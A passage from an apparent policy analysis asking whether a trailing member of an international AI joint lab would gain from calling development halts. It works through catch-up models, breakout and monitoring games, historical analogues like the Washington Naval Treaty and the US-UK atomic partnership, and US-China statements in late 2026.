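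These times assume that the follower uses its whole program. The earlier estimates for covert projects suggest that a country that could hide only 1 or 2% of its chips would take years. The table better fits an open breakout, in which a member announces that it is leaving and starts using all its chips the same day. The other members would know at once, but the time they had to respond would still shrink every year.

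Tom Davidson raises this problem for Plan A in Forethought's *Plan A's problem with dry tinder*. He compares the chips that countries would build during the pause to dry wood stored in a city with a fire outside its gates, though he accepts that the chips could help make AI safer.

Plan A addresses this by making the chips easy to destroy. *A short summary of AI 2040*, an unofficial guide to the plan, explains that China would build its new data centers in Canada and the US would build its own in Mongolia. If the deal failed, each government would be expected to destroy its chips before the other side could seize them. The guide also reports that Thomas Larsen, a co-author of the plan, considers the build-up worthwhile only if this threat is reliable, inspections work, and building quickly has large benefits. A joint lab with data centers in several countries could try something similar,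 but the threat would cover only chips that a rival can reach, not those a member keeps at home.

A longer halt is also less likely to end as planned. According to the plan, even a well-run complete stop would plausibly collapse within about a decade. If an agreement had a 10% chance of breaking down each year, it would have a 59% chance of lasting five years and a 12% chance of lasting twenty. Barnett and Scher think safety research might need decades, and a halt that long would require a much more durable agreement or strict limits on new chips. Otherwise, the halt would probably break down when the follower needed very little time to catch up.

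### Who finishes first after a restart

A follower that catches up during a halt won't necessarily stay ahead. Gan considers a case in which the follower advances from the first day while the leader waits a full 36 months. The race in his model starts with AI that automates the engineering of AI systems and ends with AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. The leader would need 18 months to finish the race if it started immediately and went at full speed.

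The follower reaches the leader's frozen position after 12 months and continues alone. It then has nothing to copy, and its own research is only 13% as fast as the leader's would be at the same capability. When the leader restarts in month 36, its compute has grown 64-fold and its research capacity eightfold. The leader finishes first, 3.6 months later, at month 39.6. According to the same equations, the leader passes the follower less than two months after restarting, and the follower would finish at about month 48.

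This result is reassuring for a leading member, but it depends on how weak Gan's follower is. The table below applies his equations to the other followers, all six months behind when the halt begins.

| Follower's own research, as a share of the leader's compute | Draws level (month) | Would finish (month) | Longest halt after which the leader still finishes first |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.7% | 12.0 | 48 | 46 months |
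| 18% | 7.6 | 31 | 24 months |
| 50% | 6.0 | 24 | 13 months |
| 100% | 4.4 | 20 | 4.4 months |

In a 36-month halt, every follower except the weakest would finish before the leader restarted. In a shorter halt, a follower with less compute than the leader may catch up and still lose. A follower with half the leader's compute would draw level after six months, but the leader could wait about 13 months and still win. Drawing level settles the race only between countries with equal compute.

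A temporary lead may be enough, though. Gan's weak follower stays ahead for almost 26 months before the leader passes it again. It could use that time to break into other countries' networks, develop weapons or demand concessions. Gan acknowledges that his analysis of breakouts applies when a temporary lead is valuable in itself. If all that mattered was who finished first, his follower would gain nothing by breaking out. A trailing member deciding whether to prolong a halt would therefore have to consider what it could do with a better model for a year or two, and whether the other members could stop it.

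### The battleship holiday of 1922 to 1936

A long halt in battleship building between the world wars left much of the naval competition open. In February 1922 the United States, Britain, Japan, France and Italy signed the Washington Naval Treaty. They agreed to stop building battleships and battlecruisers for ten years, with a few exceptions, and to scrap many existing and half-finished ships. The treaty fixed the battleship tonnage of the three largest navies, those of the United States, Britain and Japan, at a ratio of 5:5:3. The London treaty of 1930 extended the halt to the end of 1936.

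At first Japan benefited from the limits on its rivals. The US had more than a dozen big ships under construction in 1921 and far more industry than Japan to build others, so it could have pulled further ahead if Congress had kept funding them. The treaty prevented that, but it also kept Japan in third place.

The competition moved to other ships. Until 1930 the treaty restricted the size and guns of cruisers but not their total number, and Japan built a strong force of heavy cruisers, several of which secretly exceeded the size limit. Japan also converted two unfinished capital ships into aircraft carriers, as the treaty allowed, and the US did the same. Japan developed long-range, land-based naval bombers and rebuilt its old battleships with better engines and armor. The US had similar freedom but for years built less than the treaties permitted, and Congress did not authorize a navy up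 to the treaty limits until 1934.

Japan announced at the end of 1934 that it would leave the Washington treaty, and by then its engineers had started to design the largest battleships ever built. But no country got much of a head start in construction. Britain laid down two new battleships on 1 January 1937, the day after the holiday ended. The US followed in October, about a week before Japan began the *Yamato*. By the end of the Second World War, the US had completed ten new battleships and Japan two.

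Japan was closer to the US in overall naval strength soon after the holiday than it could expect to be later. In 1941 its naval planners estimated that their fleet had about 70% of the American tonnage, and would have only around 30% by 1944 as American shipyards delivered new vessels. The forecast strengthened the case for fighting soon, although the American oil embargo was a more immediate reason. Japan's two converted capital ships were among the six carriers that attacked Pearl Harbor in December 1941.

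The American shipyards played much the same role as the leader's chips in Gan's restart. They eventually gave the US the larger fleet, but Japan had already used its temporary position to start a war. A joint lab's members might have less warning than the US did, because a battleship took years to build in a shipyard that foreign observers could watch, while a large training run takes months and happens inside a building.

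## Whether a trailing member gains from a halt at all

A trailing member can catch up with the leader during a halt and still be worse off than if the joint lab had kept working. Political scientists distinguish absolute gains, which leave a state better off in its own terms, from relative gains, which improve its position against a rival. A trailing member that catches up during a halt makes a relative gain but suffers an absolute loss. No state has faced this choice with AI, so the evidence consists of formal models and a long debate among political scientists about why states refuse to cooperate.

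### What catching up costs the follower

In the constant-speed example from Gan, the follower takes twelve months to close a six-month gap, and by then it has slowed to 1/(1 + *u*), or about a fifth, of its old speed. During those twelve months it makes as much progress as it used to make in six. If the leader had kept going, the follower would have made twice as much progress in that time. It would still be six months behind, but its best model would be six months more advanced than the one it has after catching up.

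When the follower catches up, its absolute loss is the time it took minus the raw lead, which here is twelve months minus six, or six months of progress. A follower that does all its own research at constant speed has no such loss, since it does six months of work in six months. A follower that depends on copying catches up more slowly and so loses more. If the halt continues after it catches up, it keeps losing about four-fifths of a month's progress every month.

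Those figures cover only the follower's national program. A member of a joint lab also uses the lab's newest model, and for the first twelve months of the halt its own program produces nothing better. Its companies, hospitals and armed forces therefore do not benefit directly from its catching up during that time. They also go without the models the lab would have built, and its engineers miss the discoveries they would have brought home. If the member owns part of the lab, it also loses its share of the revenue from those models.

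In return, the member gets more stand-alone capability, which is useful if the lab breaks up or if the member can get better terms by threatening to leave.

### How much states care about their position

In the 1980s, one school of political scientists argued that international institutions could help states cooperate even with no government above them. Grieco (1988), in *Anarchy and the limits of cooperation*, replied that they had misunderstood how the lack of such a government discourages cooperation. He defended the realist view that a state may refuse a deal that benefits it because the deal benefits its partner more. By the same reasoning, a trailing member might want a halt that harms it if the halt harms the leader more.

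*Partners and rivals* (Tucker 1991) applied this reasoning to joint projects in advanced technology. In its model, the stronger partner weighs the benefits of working together against the weaker partner's relative gains. The weaker partner presumably counts those gains as a benefit.

*Relative Gains and the Pattern of International Cooperation* (Snidal, 1991) found that concern for relative gains obstructs cooperation between two states but matters much less when there are more. Suppose, for example, that a state cares only about its own gain minus the average gain of all other states, and a deal would give it and one partner three points each. If the partner is the only other state, the deal is worth nothing to it. If there are nine other states and only the partner gains, their average gain is a third of a point, and the deal is worth about 2.7 points.

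The value of a halt also depends on the number of rivals. Suppose two followers are six and seven months behind the leader, both kept pace before the halt, and both copy at the same rate. In Gan's equations, they advance equally fast once the leader stops, so both gain on the leader but neither gains on the other. The halt therefore helps the second-place follower less than it would if the leader were its only competitor.

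Powell (1991), in *Absolute and Relative Gains in International Relations Theory*, traced states' concern for relative gains to the constraints they face instead of assuming that some states care more than others. The important constraint in his model is how much war would harm the states fighting it. If the harm is small enough to make war a real option, a state that gains more from a deal can use that advantage to attack its partner later, so the partner has good reason to refuse. If the harm would be too great, the partner can accept. In the blog post *'Absolute Gains or Relative Gains' Kind of Misses the Point* (2024), the political scientist Steve Miller concludes that researchers should explain how much states care about relative gains, because this depends on how secure they are.

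In *The Relative-Gains Problem for International Cooperation* (Grieco, Powell and Snidal, 1993), Grieco objected that the assumptions in Snidal's model avoided the realist argument and that Powell's model left out other reasons for states to care about relative gains. Snidal answered with a further proof that his result did not depend on the disputed assumptions. The dispute mostly does not concern two rivals that might fight each other, a case in which all three expect relative gains to matter.

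A state can also profit from a stronger position without fighting. In Fearon's (2018) model in *Cooperation, Conflict, and the Costs of Anarchy*, arms also influence how states settle disputes. A trailing member with better AI of its own might get its way more often over trade or territory. Fearon adds that arming for deterrence makes the status quo less valuable to the state that pays for it. Similarly, the more a member spends on a large national program in case the lab fails, the less it might get out of membership and the less it might mind when the lab stops.

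### Whether one lead in AI decides everything

A joint lab of the US and China comes close to the two-rival case. In his *Foreign Affairs* essay *The Myth of the AI Race* (2026), former Pentagon official Colin Kahl estimates that American companies control roughly 70% of the world's AI compute and Chinese companies around 10%. A lead can also serve as a weapon, since the best models already break into computer networks. Relative position therefore probably matters a good deal between these two countries, though how much depends on whether the country that leads in AI models also wins everything else.

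The Trump administration's AI action plan of July 2025, as Kahl describes it, holds that whichever country dominates AI will gain overwhelming economic, military and geopolitical advantages. On this view, a trailing member should accept almost any absolute loss for a chance to get ahead. But it would have to get ahead and stay there long enough to use the lead. The follower in Gan's central case, progressing at a fifth of its old speed, is poorly placed to do that.

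Kahl argues that the United States and China compete over models, compute, technical standards and the use of AI in robots, factories and weapons, and that a lead in one of these does not automatically bring a lead in the others. He expects American companies to keep the best models while Chinese companies spread cheaper, slightly less advanced ones around the world and build AI into machines. He writes that for many everyday tasks, the difference between the best American and Chinese models is already marginal.

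If Kahl is right, catching up at the frontier is worth less to China than the action plan implies. Kahl does not discuss halts, but his argument suggests another way China could gain from one, without catching up in training. Existing models stay in use during a halt, so a country that is good at using them in factories could keep gaining there while the American lead in new models stays the same.

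His view fits today's AI better than the action plan's does. It would be weaker if AI systems did most AI research, because a country that led in such automated research could probably extend its lead to chips, robots and weapons.

### A halt in a state's own interest

A trailing member might also want a halt because it fears what the lab is building. In *Are we Doomed to an AI Race*, Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) use a game between two states to argue that a moratorium on superintelligence can serve a state's own interest. One state is ahead and the other behind, and each either pauses or races. In the game, there is a 15% chance that humans lose control of the winning system if a state wins by racing, and no chance if it wins after pausing. The 15% figure is based on surveys of AI researchers.

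A state that wins safely gets 1, and the loser gets 1 − *W*, where *W* is the winner's advantage. Each state loses *C* if control is lost. If a state races while its rival pauses, its chance of winning rises, and the lower that chance was, the larger the factor by which it rises.

Suppose the trailing state has a one-in-ten chance of winning when both do the same thing, and *W* is 1. With the authors' other settings, it can raise this to one in three by racing while the leader pauses. Their formula gives it these payoffs:

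| What the two states do | Trailing state's payoff if *C* = 3 | Trailing state's payoff if *C* = 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Both pause | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Leader pauses, trailing state races | 0.13 | 0.03 |
| Both race | −0.37 | −0.67 |
| Leader races, trailing state pauses | −0.41 | −0.71 |

*C* is how bad losing control is relative to how good a safe win is. When *C* is 3, the trailing state does best by racing while the leader pauses ("Subversion" is the paper's term for this). When *C* is 5, the trailing state prefers to pause as well. The switch comes at about 3.7, compared with 1.6 for two equal states and 4.2 for a state that is hopelessly behind. The leader in this example would join a mutual pause even if *C* were zero, so the trailing state is harder to persuade.

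These thresholds depend on the assumptions. If *W* is 0.7, the trailing state's threshold falls from 3.7 to 2.3. If racing carries a 5% risk instead of 15%, the threshold rises to about 6.

The table also shows that the trailing state always does better if both pause than if both race, however far behind it is. This is because the difference in the paper's formula is 15% of the sum of *C* and the state's payoff from a mutual pause, which is never negative. Only the chance to race alone gives the trailing state a reason to break a mutual pause. If inspectors could reliably rule that out, it would want the halt for safety alone, even with no prospect of catching up.

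The result depends on the assumption that delay does not reduce the winner's benefit when both states pause. In the model, a state that pauses can lose speed against a racing rival, but if both pause, the winner gets the full benefit of a perfectly safe system. Each state also chooses only once, both face the same known *C*, and the contest ends when one of them succeeds. Most of these limits are listed in the paper, which has not yet been peer reviewed. Two of its authors are affiliated with the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a prohibition on superintelligence.

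Roussel and colleagues also argue that people increasingly see losing control as dangerous, which would make a moratorium more attractive. But they cite American polls, which are weak evidence of how the Chinese government, the most likely close rival, judges the danger.

### When a halt freezes a disadvantage

If inspectors stop every national program, the trailing member does not improve its position and may even object to the halt. In the game that Roussel and colleagues describe, a state with a one-in-ten chance of winning is safer after a mutual pause, but its chance of winning is still one in ten.

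In 1963 the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union agreed to halt all nuclear tests except those underground. China, which had no bomb yet, refused to sign the treaty and denounced it as a fraud that protected the nuclear monopoly of the countries behind it. China exploded its first bomb in October 1964.

In Gan's agreement game, a halt is less stable when one country is in a weak position. Each country compares the value of a lasting halt with what it could gain by advancing secretly. With Gan's illustrative numbers, a halt can hold for almost 19 months if the countries have equal stakes and both pay for monitoring. If the follower expects only 40% of the control over what comes after an open race, the halt can hold for only about three months, because it leaves the follower with that small share and a successful secret advance would give it full control. The follower still prefers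 a halt to an open race, which is more dangerous and more expensive.

The effect of a freeze on the trailing member also depends on whether that member was catching up or falling behind. The evidence is mixed on whether Chinese developers are gaining on American ones or falling further behind. In a two-year freeze, a member that had been gaining a month on the leader each year would miss two months of catching up, while one that had been losing a month each year would avoid falling two months further behind. Chinese officials who believed that chip controls were working would therefore have a stronger reason to accept a strict halt than officials who thought China was about to catch up.

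### Position, risk and benefits

The member's choice comes down to an inequality. It gains from a halt if

position gained + risk avoided > benefits lost

To compare the three amounts, we measure each in units of what the member loses when the joint lab's next models arrive a month late. The member therefore loses six units in a six-month halt. The position gained is *wm*, where *m* is the number of months by which the gap shrinks and *w* is the value to the member of each month. The risk avoided is *rD*, where *r* is the reduction in the chance of a catastrophe and *D* is the harm a catastrophe would do.

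All values in the table below are illustrative. A catastrophe does as much harm as 300 months of delay, so cutting its chance by one percentage point is worth three units. The near rival is six months behind and mostly copies, and it values a month of position as much as a month of joint progress (*w* = 1). The first two rows assume that the leading member's companies make no progress while the near rival's keep working. The distant partner has too little capacity to benefit from a narrower gap.

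| Six-month halt | Position gained | Risk avoided | Benefits lost | Net gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Near rival, halt cuts risk by 1 point | 4.1 | 3 | 6 | 1.1 |
| Near rival, halt cuts no risk | 4.1 | 0 | 6 | −1.9 |
| Near rival, all national programs stop, risk cut by 1 point | 0 | 3 | 6 | −3 |
| Distant partner, risk cut by 1 point | 0 | 3 | 6 | −3 |
| Distant partner, risk cut by 3 points | 0 | 9 | 6 | 3 |

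The near rival in the second row has the motive that the objection to joint labs assumes, but it still loses from the halt. To gain from a halt with no safety benefit, it would have to value a month of position at more than about 1.45 months of joint progress. If it did all its own research, it would close the gap in six months and would gain if it valued a month of position at more than one month of joint progress. The objection therefore applies most strongly to a near rival that can do its own research, has only one serious competitor and believes it could use a lead to coerce that competitor.

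Such a rival might not want a long halt. If it mostly copies, it gains less ground with each month of the halt, but the joint progress it loses each month stays the same. After about five months, it closes the gap at half the initial rate. If it values closing the gap by one month as much as two months of joint progress, and expects no safety benefit, it should want the halt to end then, unless it places extra value on drawing level.

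The distant partner gains only a lower risk of catastrophe from a halt, which it must weigh against its losses. If it is an ally of the leader, a halt may even worsen its position, because helping the near rival weakens the country that protects it. Its vote then depends mainly on how bad it thinks a catastrophe would be. If it considers a catastrophe as bad as 3,000 months of delay instead of 300, a six-month halt is worthwhile when it cuts the risk by more than 0.2 percentage points.

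## How the leading member might respond

A leading member that does not want a halt can comply, comply while rebuilding at home, or leave the lab openly. It can also refuse from the start to give other members the power to halt. Its choice changes what the trailing member gains. No government has faced this choice with AI, so the best guides are the public positions of the US and China, how the US ended its atomic partnership with Britain in 1946, and Gan's agreement game, which uses invented payoffs.

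### Four options and what they need

The results below come from Gan's constant-speed equations and assume that the trailing member is six months behind, gets most of its progress by copying, and works at full speed through a six-month halt. Speeds are relative to both countries' pace before the halt.

| Leader's response | What it needs | Gap left after six months |
|---|---|---|
| Comply, with its own companies stopped too | Patience | 31% |
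| Comply, with a home program at half speed | Chips and engineers at home, and rules that let national programs continue | 66% |
| Leave after one month with half of the lab's compute | Compute on its own soil, usable weights, staff, a lawful exit | 74% |
| Refuse from the start, so that no halt happens | A program strong enough to do without partners | 100% |

It makes sense for the leader to comply with a short halt, because the halt shortens its lead only slightly, while leaving would probably end the partnership for good. A leader that accepts a halt it considers needless can also expect more cooperation when it wants a halt itself.

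If the halt binds only the joint lab, the leading member could lawfully rebuild at home. It would recall its engineers, move chips from serving customers to research and let its companies carry on. Even at half speed, this would roughly halve the trailing member's gain, and at full speed it would remove it. But after six months of rebuilding, the leading member would have little reason to send its best engineers back to the joint lab.

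Forethought designed its Intelsat-style lab to make leaving openly harder. Half of the chips would be on American soil. Under Gan's square-root assumption, they would support 71% of the lab's research speed, unless another founder used the kill switches first. The US would also need five other founders to help decrypt the weights. Without them, American engineers who still had the training code could train a replacement model. But if retraining took three months, only 52% of the gap would be left at the end of the sixth month, and the US would have done better to stay in the lab and rebuild at home.

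The partners would have other ways to discourage the US from leaving. Forethought lists threats they could use to persuade the US to join, such as banning their citizens from working on American AI projects and withholding chips or the machines that make them. They could make the same threats if the US wanted to leave. Losing staff would hurt the US immediately, but losing access to chipmaking machines would take years to matter because chips already installed keep working.

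A lawful exit takes time too. Forethought's draft treaty has no withdrawal clause. Under the usual rules of international law, a state often cannot withdraw from such a treaty, and when it can, it must give twelve months' notice. The nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty requires three months' notice, and the 1972 treaty limiting missile defenses required six. If the leader had to observe the halt during a twelve-month notice period, it would use up its whole lead, so a leader in a hurry would probably break the treaty instead.

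Some American writers would have the US refuse a joint lab from the start. In *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would be a Disastrous Mistake*, Dodge and Hochberg (2026) argue that China wants international limits because it is behind. They expect that courts would make American companies obey the limits, while the Chinese Communist Party would let Chinese companies ignore them. They recommend that the US deny China chips, chipmaking tools and talent, and develop AI as fast as it can.

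Their argument is strongest against a halt without inspections. They also claim that inspectors could not check chips or electricity, yet their own policy depends on tracking chips well enough to keep them out of China. If the US can do that, inspectors could probably count many chips too. If the leader refuses, it also gives up its partners' money and talent, and any chance of stopping its rival's program along with its own.

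### The payoffs in the agreement game

Gan's game shows when a leader would rather keep a halt than break it. The leader proposes a level of monitoring, and the follower accepts or refuses. If it refuses, both race. If it accepts, both pay for the monitoring in advance, and each then either pauses or advances in secret. A country that catches the other advancing can restart its own program or stay paused.

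Survival is worth 1 to each country, and full control over what comes afterward is worth another 4. A catastrophe destroys both.

| What happens | Chance of catastrophe | Country's share of control | Country's costs | Country's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both pause (cooperation) | 10% | Half | 0.2 | 2.5 |
| It advances and the rival never answers (successful breakout) | 20% | All | 0.8 | 3.2 |
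| Both advance (contested race) | 40% | Half | 0.8 | 1.0 |
| It waits while the rival advances | 20% | None | 0.2 | 0.6 |

The payoff for cooperation is 0.9 × (1 + 2) − 0.2 = 2.5, and the other payoffs are calculated the same way. Gan says no evidence guides the values of survival and control, and the other inputs are illustrative too.

Without monitoring, each country does better by advancing, whatever its rival does. Its payoff is 3.2 instead of 2.5 if the rival pauses, and 1.0 instead of 0.6 if the rival advances. Both therefore advance and get 1.0, although both would prefer the 2.5 from a mutual pause. Monitoring can change this only if a country that detects a breakout would respond.

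### When the threat to restart is credible

Suppose inspectors catch the follower advancing. If the leader restarts, it regains half of the control, a share worth 2, and has a 60% chance of surviving to use it, for an expected gain of 1.2. It also spends an extra 0.6 on development and raises its risk of not surviving by 20 percentage points. Survival is worth 1, so the added risk is a loss of 0.2, and the total loss is 0.8. The gain is larger, so the leader would restart, and the follower should believe the threat to do so.

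In a joint lab, the leader may be unable to restart so easily. If its engineers, chips and weights are all in the lab, and other members can block its access to them, it has to rebuild at home first. If rebuilding lowered its payoff from restarting by more than 0.4, waiting would be the better choice. Safeguards that stop the leader from breaking out therefore weaken its threat to respond to another member's breakout. A trailing member with a large program at home would have less to fear from cheating on a partner that had put everything into the lab.

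### How much monitoring deters a breakout

Let *m* be the average number of findings per month that inspectors would make about a secret program, and *w* the response window in months. They catch the program in time with probability 1 − e^(−*mw*). A country that cheats gets 3.2 if nobody finds out in time and 1.0 if somebody does. Complying is at least as good if

e^(−*mw*) × (3.2 − 1.0) ≤ 2.5 − 1.0

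This requires *mw* to be at least ln(2.2/1.5), or 0.383. With a response window of 12 months, *m* must be at least 0.0319, about one finding every 31 months. At that rate, the inspectors would catch only 32% of secret programs in time. That is enough because a state that cheats gains 0.7 over cooperation if it succeeds and loses 1.5 if it fails.

A leading member might not accept a 68% chance that a breakout would succeed, even if the follower had no reason to try one. Cutting the chance to 10% would take six times as much monitoring.

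In the example, monitoring costs each country 27*m*, and cooperation is worth 1.5 more than a race, so neither will accept an *m* above 1.5/27, or 0.0556. Deterring a breakout requires an *m* of at least 0.383/*w*. If the window *w* is shorter than 6.89 months, the monitoring needed to deter a breakout costs each country more than it gains by cooperating instead of racing.

The follower's catch-up time sets the window, which shrinks as chips accumulate during the halt. The window falls below 6.89 months in month 18.9, and the example agreement can hold until then. At month 18, the payoff from cooperation after monitoring costs is 1.044, slightly more than that of a race. By month 24 it is 0.699, so both countries would refuse to continue.

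These dates assume that the leader restarts on the day of the finding. If restarting takes one month, the agreement holds until month 14.8, and if it takes two, until month 10.9. Halving the cost of monitoring would extend the agreement to month 31.8, while doubling it would prevent the agreement from holding even at the start.

A leader that expects the follower to cheat does better by advancing too, so even good monitoring cannot guarantee cooperation. If inspectors would make 0.045 findings a month and the window is 12 months, the payoffs imply that the leader should comply only if it thinks the follower is at least 52% likely to comply. With the minimum monitoring that deters a breakout, the leader would have to be certain that the follower will comply.

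### Rivals that are nearly equal

The example agreement lasts 18.9 months because the follower is weak. Gan repeats the calculation for stronger rivals at the same monitoring cost:

| The rival | Response window at the start (months) | Agreement can hold until |
|---|---|---|
| Six months behind, own research worth 1.7% of the leader's compute | 12.0 | Month 18.9 |
| Six months behind, 7% | 9.1 | Month 8.0 |
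| Six months behind, 18% | 7.6 | Month 2.5 |
| Six months behind, 50% | 6.0 | Never |
| Six months behind, equal compute | 4.4 | Never |
| Equal in capability and compute, 12-month lead needed to win | 12.0 | Month 12.4 |
| Equal in capability and compute, 6-month lead needed to win | 6.0 | Never |

Catch-up time is zero for two equal countries, so Gan measures the window by how large a lead a secret program needs for a decisive advantage. If six months of progress would give it that advantage, the agreement cannot start.

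The 18% row is the most likely one for a near rival that has mobilized its chips. In that row, the agreement lasts two and a half months, which is hardly worth the negotiations. But halving the cost of monitoring would reduce the required window to 3.45 months and make an agreement possible at the start, even with a follower that has as much compute as the leader.

The leader can cheat too, and its chips also accumulate. In the main example, the trailing member always has 12 months to answer a breakout by the leader. If that window starts at 12 months but shrinks as compute grows, the agreement ends in month 12.4 instead of 18.9, and the trailing member is the one running out of time.

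The game covers a single round of decisions. Gan notes that repeated renewals might make cooperation easier, while false alarms could make it harder.

### A leader too frightened to restart

The illustrative payoffs assume a 40% chance of catastrophe if both countries race. In the scenario behind Gan's calibration, the risk is much higher, at 75% if one country develops AI at full speed and 80% if two race. At 80%, half of the control is worth only 0.2 × 2 = 0.4 to the leader, less than the 0.6 in extra development costs. The leader would rather keep waiting, even after detecting the follower's breakout, so its threat to restart is not credible and no amount of monitoring can deter a breakout.

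Safety research during the pause makes a later race less deadly, so the threat to race becomes credible after 6.1 months. At the usual monitoring cost, the agreement can hold only between months 6.1 and 10.4. The danger therefore comes in the first half-year, rather than at the end as in the main example.

A lower risk creates the opposite problem. If development by one country carries a 25% chance of catastrophe, a race carries a 28% chance, and the leader would restart from the first day. But a pause prevents less harm when the risk is lower, so the countries would spend less on monitoring, and the agreement could hold for only about three days.

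A leader that opposed the halt presumably thinks the danger is low, so it would restart readily but see little reason to pay for inspections. A leader that wanted the halt out of fear would pay for inspections, but the follower might doubt that it would ever restart. A leader has to sound worried about AI to reassure its partners that it will keep a halt, but it also has to sound willing to race if it wants to deter them from cheating.

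### Holding back before any vote

A leading member that expects unwanted halts can keep its best people and ideas at home years before any halt occurs. It doesn't need an exit clause to do this, and its partners might not notice.

Suppose a team of researchers makes 20% more progress toward better models in the joint lab than at home, because the lab has more compute, but makes none while the lab is halted. If the lab is halted for a fraction *h* of the time, the team's work is worth 1.2 × (1 − *h*) in the lab and 1 at home. The leader should keep the team at home once *h* exceeds one-sixth, or two months a year. As teams stay away, the lab becomes less productive. If its advantage drops to 10%, the leader should keep the next team at home once halts exceed just over one month a year.

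The leader may hold back even sooner, because whatever its team discovers in the lab also reaches the trailing member. It can withhold ideas more easily than people, since an engineer can offer the lab a good method and save a better one for the national program. Forethought's limit on training runs outside the lab would restrict what the leader could build at home, but would not stop it from developing new ideas or testing them on a small scale.

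The leading member might move work from the joint lab to its home program. This would hurt the trailing member even before it called for a halt, because it would learn less from the lab and the leader's home program would be stronger when a halt came. A halt would also do less for safety, because more of the dangerous work would be happening outside the lab.

A large enough lab could outweigh this. If it had three times the compute of the leader's national program, as Forethought's plan might allow, its research would be about 1.7 times as fast under the square-root assumption. The leader's team would then be worth more in the lab even if halts took up five months a year. A lab only slightly better than its members' national programs would have much more trouble keeping the leader's best researchers.

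### The atomic partnership with Britain

In the summer of 1941 a British committee concluded that a uranium bomb was feasible, and Britain shared its report with the Americans. President Roosevelt proposed a joint effort that October. The British, who thought they were ahead, responded coolly. By the end of 1942 the American program was far larger, and in January 1943 the US restricted what it shared with Britain.

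Churchill and Roosevelt restored the partnership in the Quebec Agreement of August 1943. Each country promised not to use the bomb against anyone else without the other's consent. This gave Britain, the trailing partner, a veto over the bomb's use but not over its development. British scientists joined the American project, including a group at Los Alamos, where the bombs were designed and built. The United States kept control of the factories, most of the staff and the finished bombs. Britain consented to the use of the bomb against Japan in July 1945.

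In 1944 the two leaders had also agreed to continue full cooperation after the war, but their agreement did not bind Congress. The McMahon Act, which President Truman signed in August 1946, banned sharing secret atomic information with any foreign country. Most members of Congress did not know about the Quebec Agreement when they voted. Leading senators who learned of the British veto in 1947 insisted on ending it. Britain gave it up in January 1948, in a deal that also covered uranium supplies and a limited exchange of information.

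A year earlier, Britain had decided to build its own bomb. William Penney, who had worked at Los Alamos, led the design of a bomb that resembled the one dropped on Nagasaki. Britain tested it in October 1952, more than seven years after the first American test. Four weeks later, the US tested its first hydrogen device. Full cooperation resumed only in 1958, after Britain had shown that it could build hydrogen bombs.

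The US could leave easily because it had everything it needed at home. A joint lab with half its chips abroad and a divided key would put the leader in a weaker position. The cut-off stopped new American knowledge from reaching Britain, but British scientists kept what they had already learned. The case can't show how fast a follower gains on a halted leader, because American work never stopped.

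Britain was a close wartime ally and had never used its veto over American use of atomic weapons to block the US, yet American politicians still found the veto unacceptable once they knew about it. Letting another country halt American AI development would probably meet at least as much resistance, especially if that country were China.

### American and Chinese positions in late 2026

Treasury Secretary Bessent said on 8 September 2026 that the US cannot pause because China will not. This fits the game, in which a leader that is sure its rival will advance gets 1.0 by racing and 0.6 by waiting. His argument is not a reason to refuse a mutual pause that the US can verify. The Center for American Progress notes that Chinese cooperation might therefore change the American position, though it might not.

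Four days later Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, published "We Must Pace the Frontier". He proposed independent evaluators inside AI companies, coordination between developers, and international cooperation, according to NDTV Profit's *China Differs On Anthropic CEO's AI Slowdown Call*. He wants to slow development without stopping it. He also wrote that a Chinese lead would pose "grave danger for the United States and the world" and urged continued limits on chip sales to China, according to The News International's *China hits back at Anthropic CEO's AI slowdown call* (2026). In effect, he wants the US to slow down while making it harder for China to catch up.

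China objected to that combination. Its Foreign Ministry condemned "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition". The state-backed *Global Times* said Amodei's real aim was to curb Chinese AI and preserve American dominance, according to Mint's *AI development pace debate grows*. The Insider's *Китай обвинил ИИ-компании США в разжигании конфронтации* reports that China's minister of state security accused some countries of using national security as a pretext to restrict access to advanced technology.

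According to the Center for American Progress, a post by Chinese state television in late August set two conditions for talks. The two sides would have to distinguish real security threats from technological competition, and the US would have to show that any rules also applied to its own companies. The post asked for independent audits of companies such as Anthropic. Members of a joint lab would also need to distinguish real security threats from competition when a trailing state called for a halt.

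These statements are some evidence that the trailing state is not eager for halts. China, which is behind, publicly treats calls to slow down as the leader's way of keeping it behind. But it was responding to a proposal that came with chip restrictions and gave it no power over American development, so it might feel differently about a halt that it had the power to call.

At their September summit, Trump and President Xi Jinping agreed to a regular dialogue on AI and a channel for reporting incidents. Khaleej Times' *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents* (2026) reports that Trump said beforehand he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is" and claimed that China did too. Xi called for keeping AI under human control. In November, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the dialogue would include exchanges on testing models before release. The dialogue carries no commitment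 to slow development, according to ChinaTechNews.com's *US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent on AI race with China* (2026).

The two presidents met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. According to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), Bessent said afterward that they had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions that use AI, and he also said that American labs needed to maintain their lead. Three days before the meeting, the US had tightened China's access to advanced chips, including chips that Chinese companies rent in other countries. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* notes that no written statement from the talks includes the military agreement.

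Chris McGuire, a former US National Security Council official, doubts that the US and China can agree on much more for now. In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, he argues that cooperation is harder because the US is ahead but China is close enough to believe it can catch up.

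## Rules that limit catch-up and keep the power to halt

A joint lab could stop members from misusing halts by making halts nearly impossible to call, but then it would lose its main advantage for safety. If halts are to stay easy to call, other rules have to make them less useful to a member that is behind. Nobody has tried such rules on AI. The evidence is a handful of incomplete proposals and Gan's equations, which give rough estimates of some of the effects.

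In the table, "inference" means that the rule follows from how catch-up works and comes from no published plan.

| Rule | What it limits | Origin |
|---|---|---|
| A halt of the lab also stops large national programs | Own research at home | Scher and colleagues want a halt to cover all countries; the automatic link to a joint lab is an inference |
| Staff, code and weights stay sealed during a halt | Diffusion from the lab | Forethought would split the key to the weights; the rest is an inference |
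| Members' idle compute stays under joint control | Own research at home | Inference, with a relative in Plan A |
| The member that calls a halt opens its own program first | Halts called in bad faith | Inference |
| A halt lapses unless a larger majority renews it | Long needless halts | Inference |
| Test results start a halt, without a vote | Votes cast for advantage | Hastings-Woodhouse, Forethought |
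| Safety research continues and members share it | The temptation to break out | Gan |

### How many months a rule could buy

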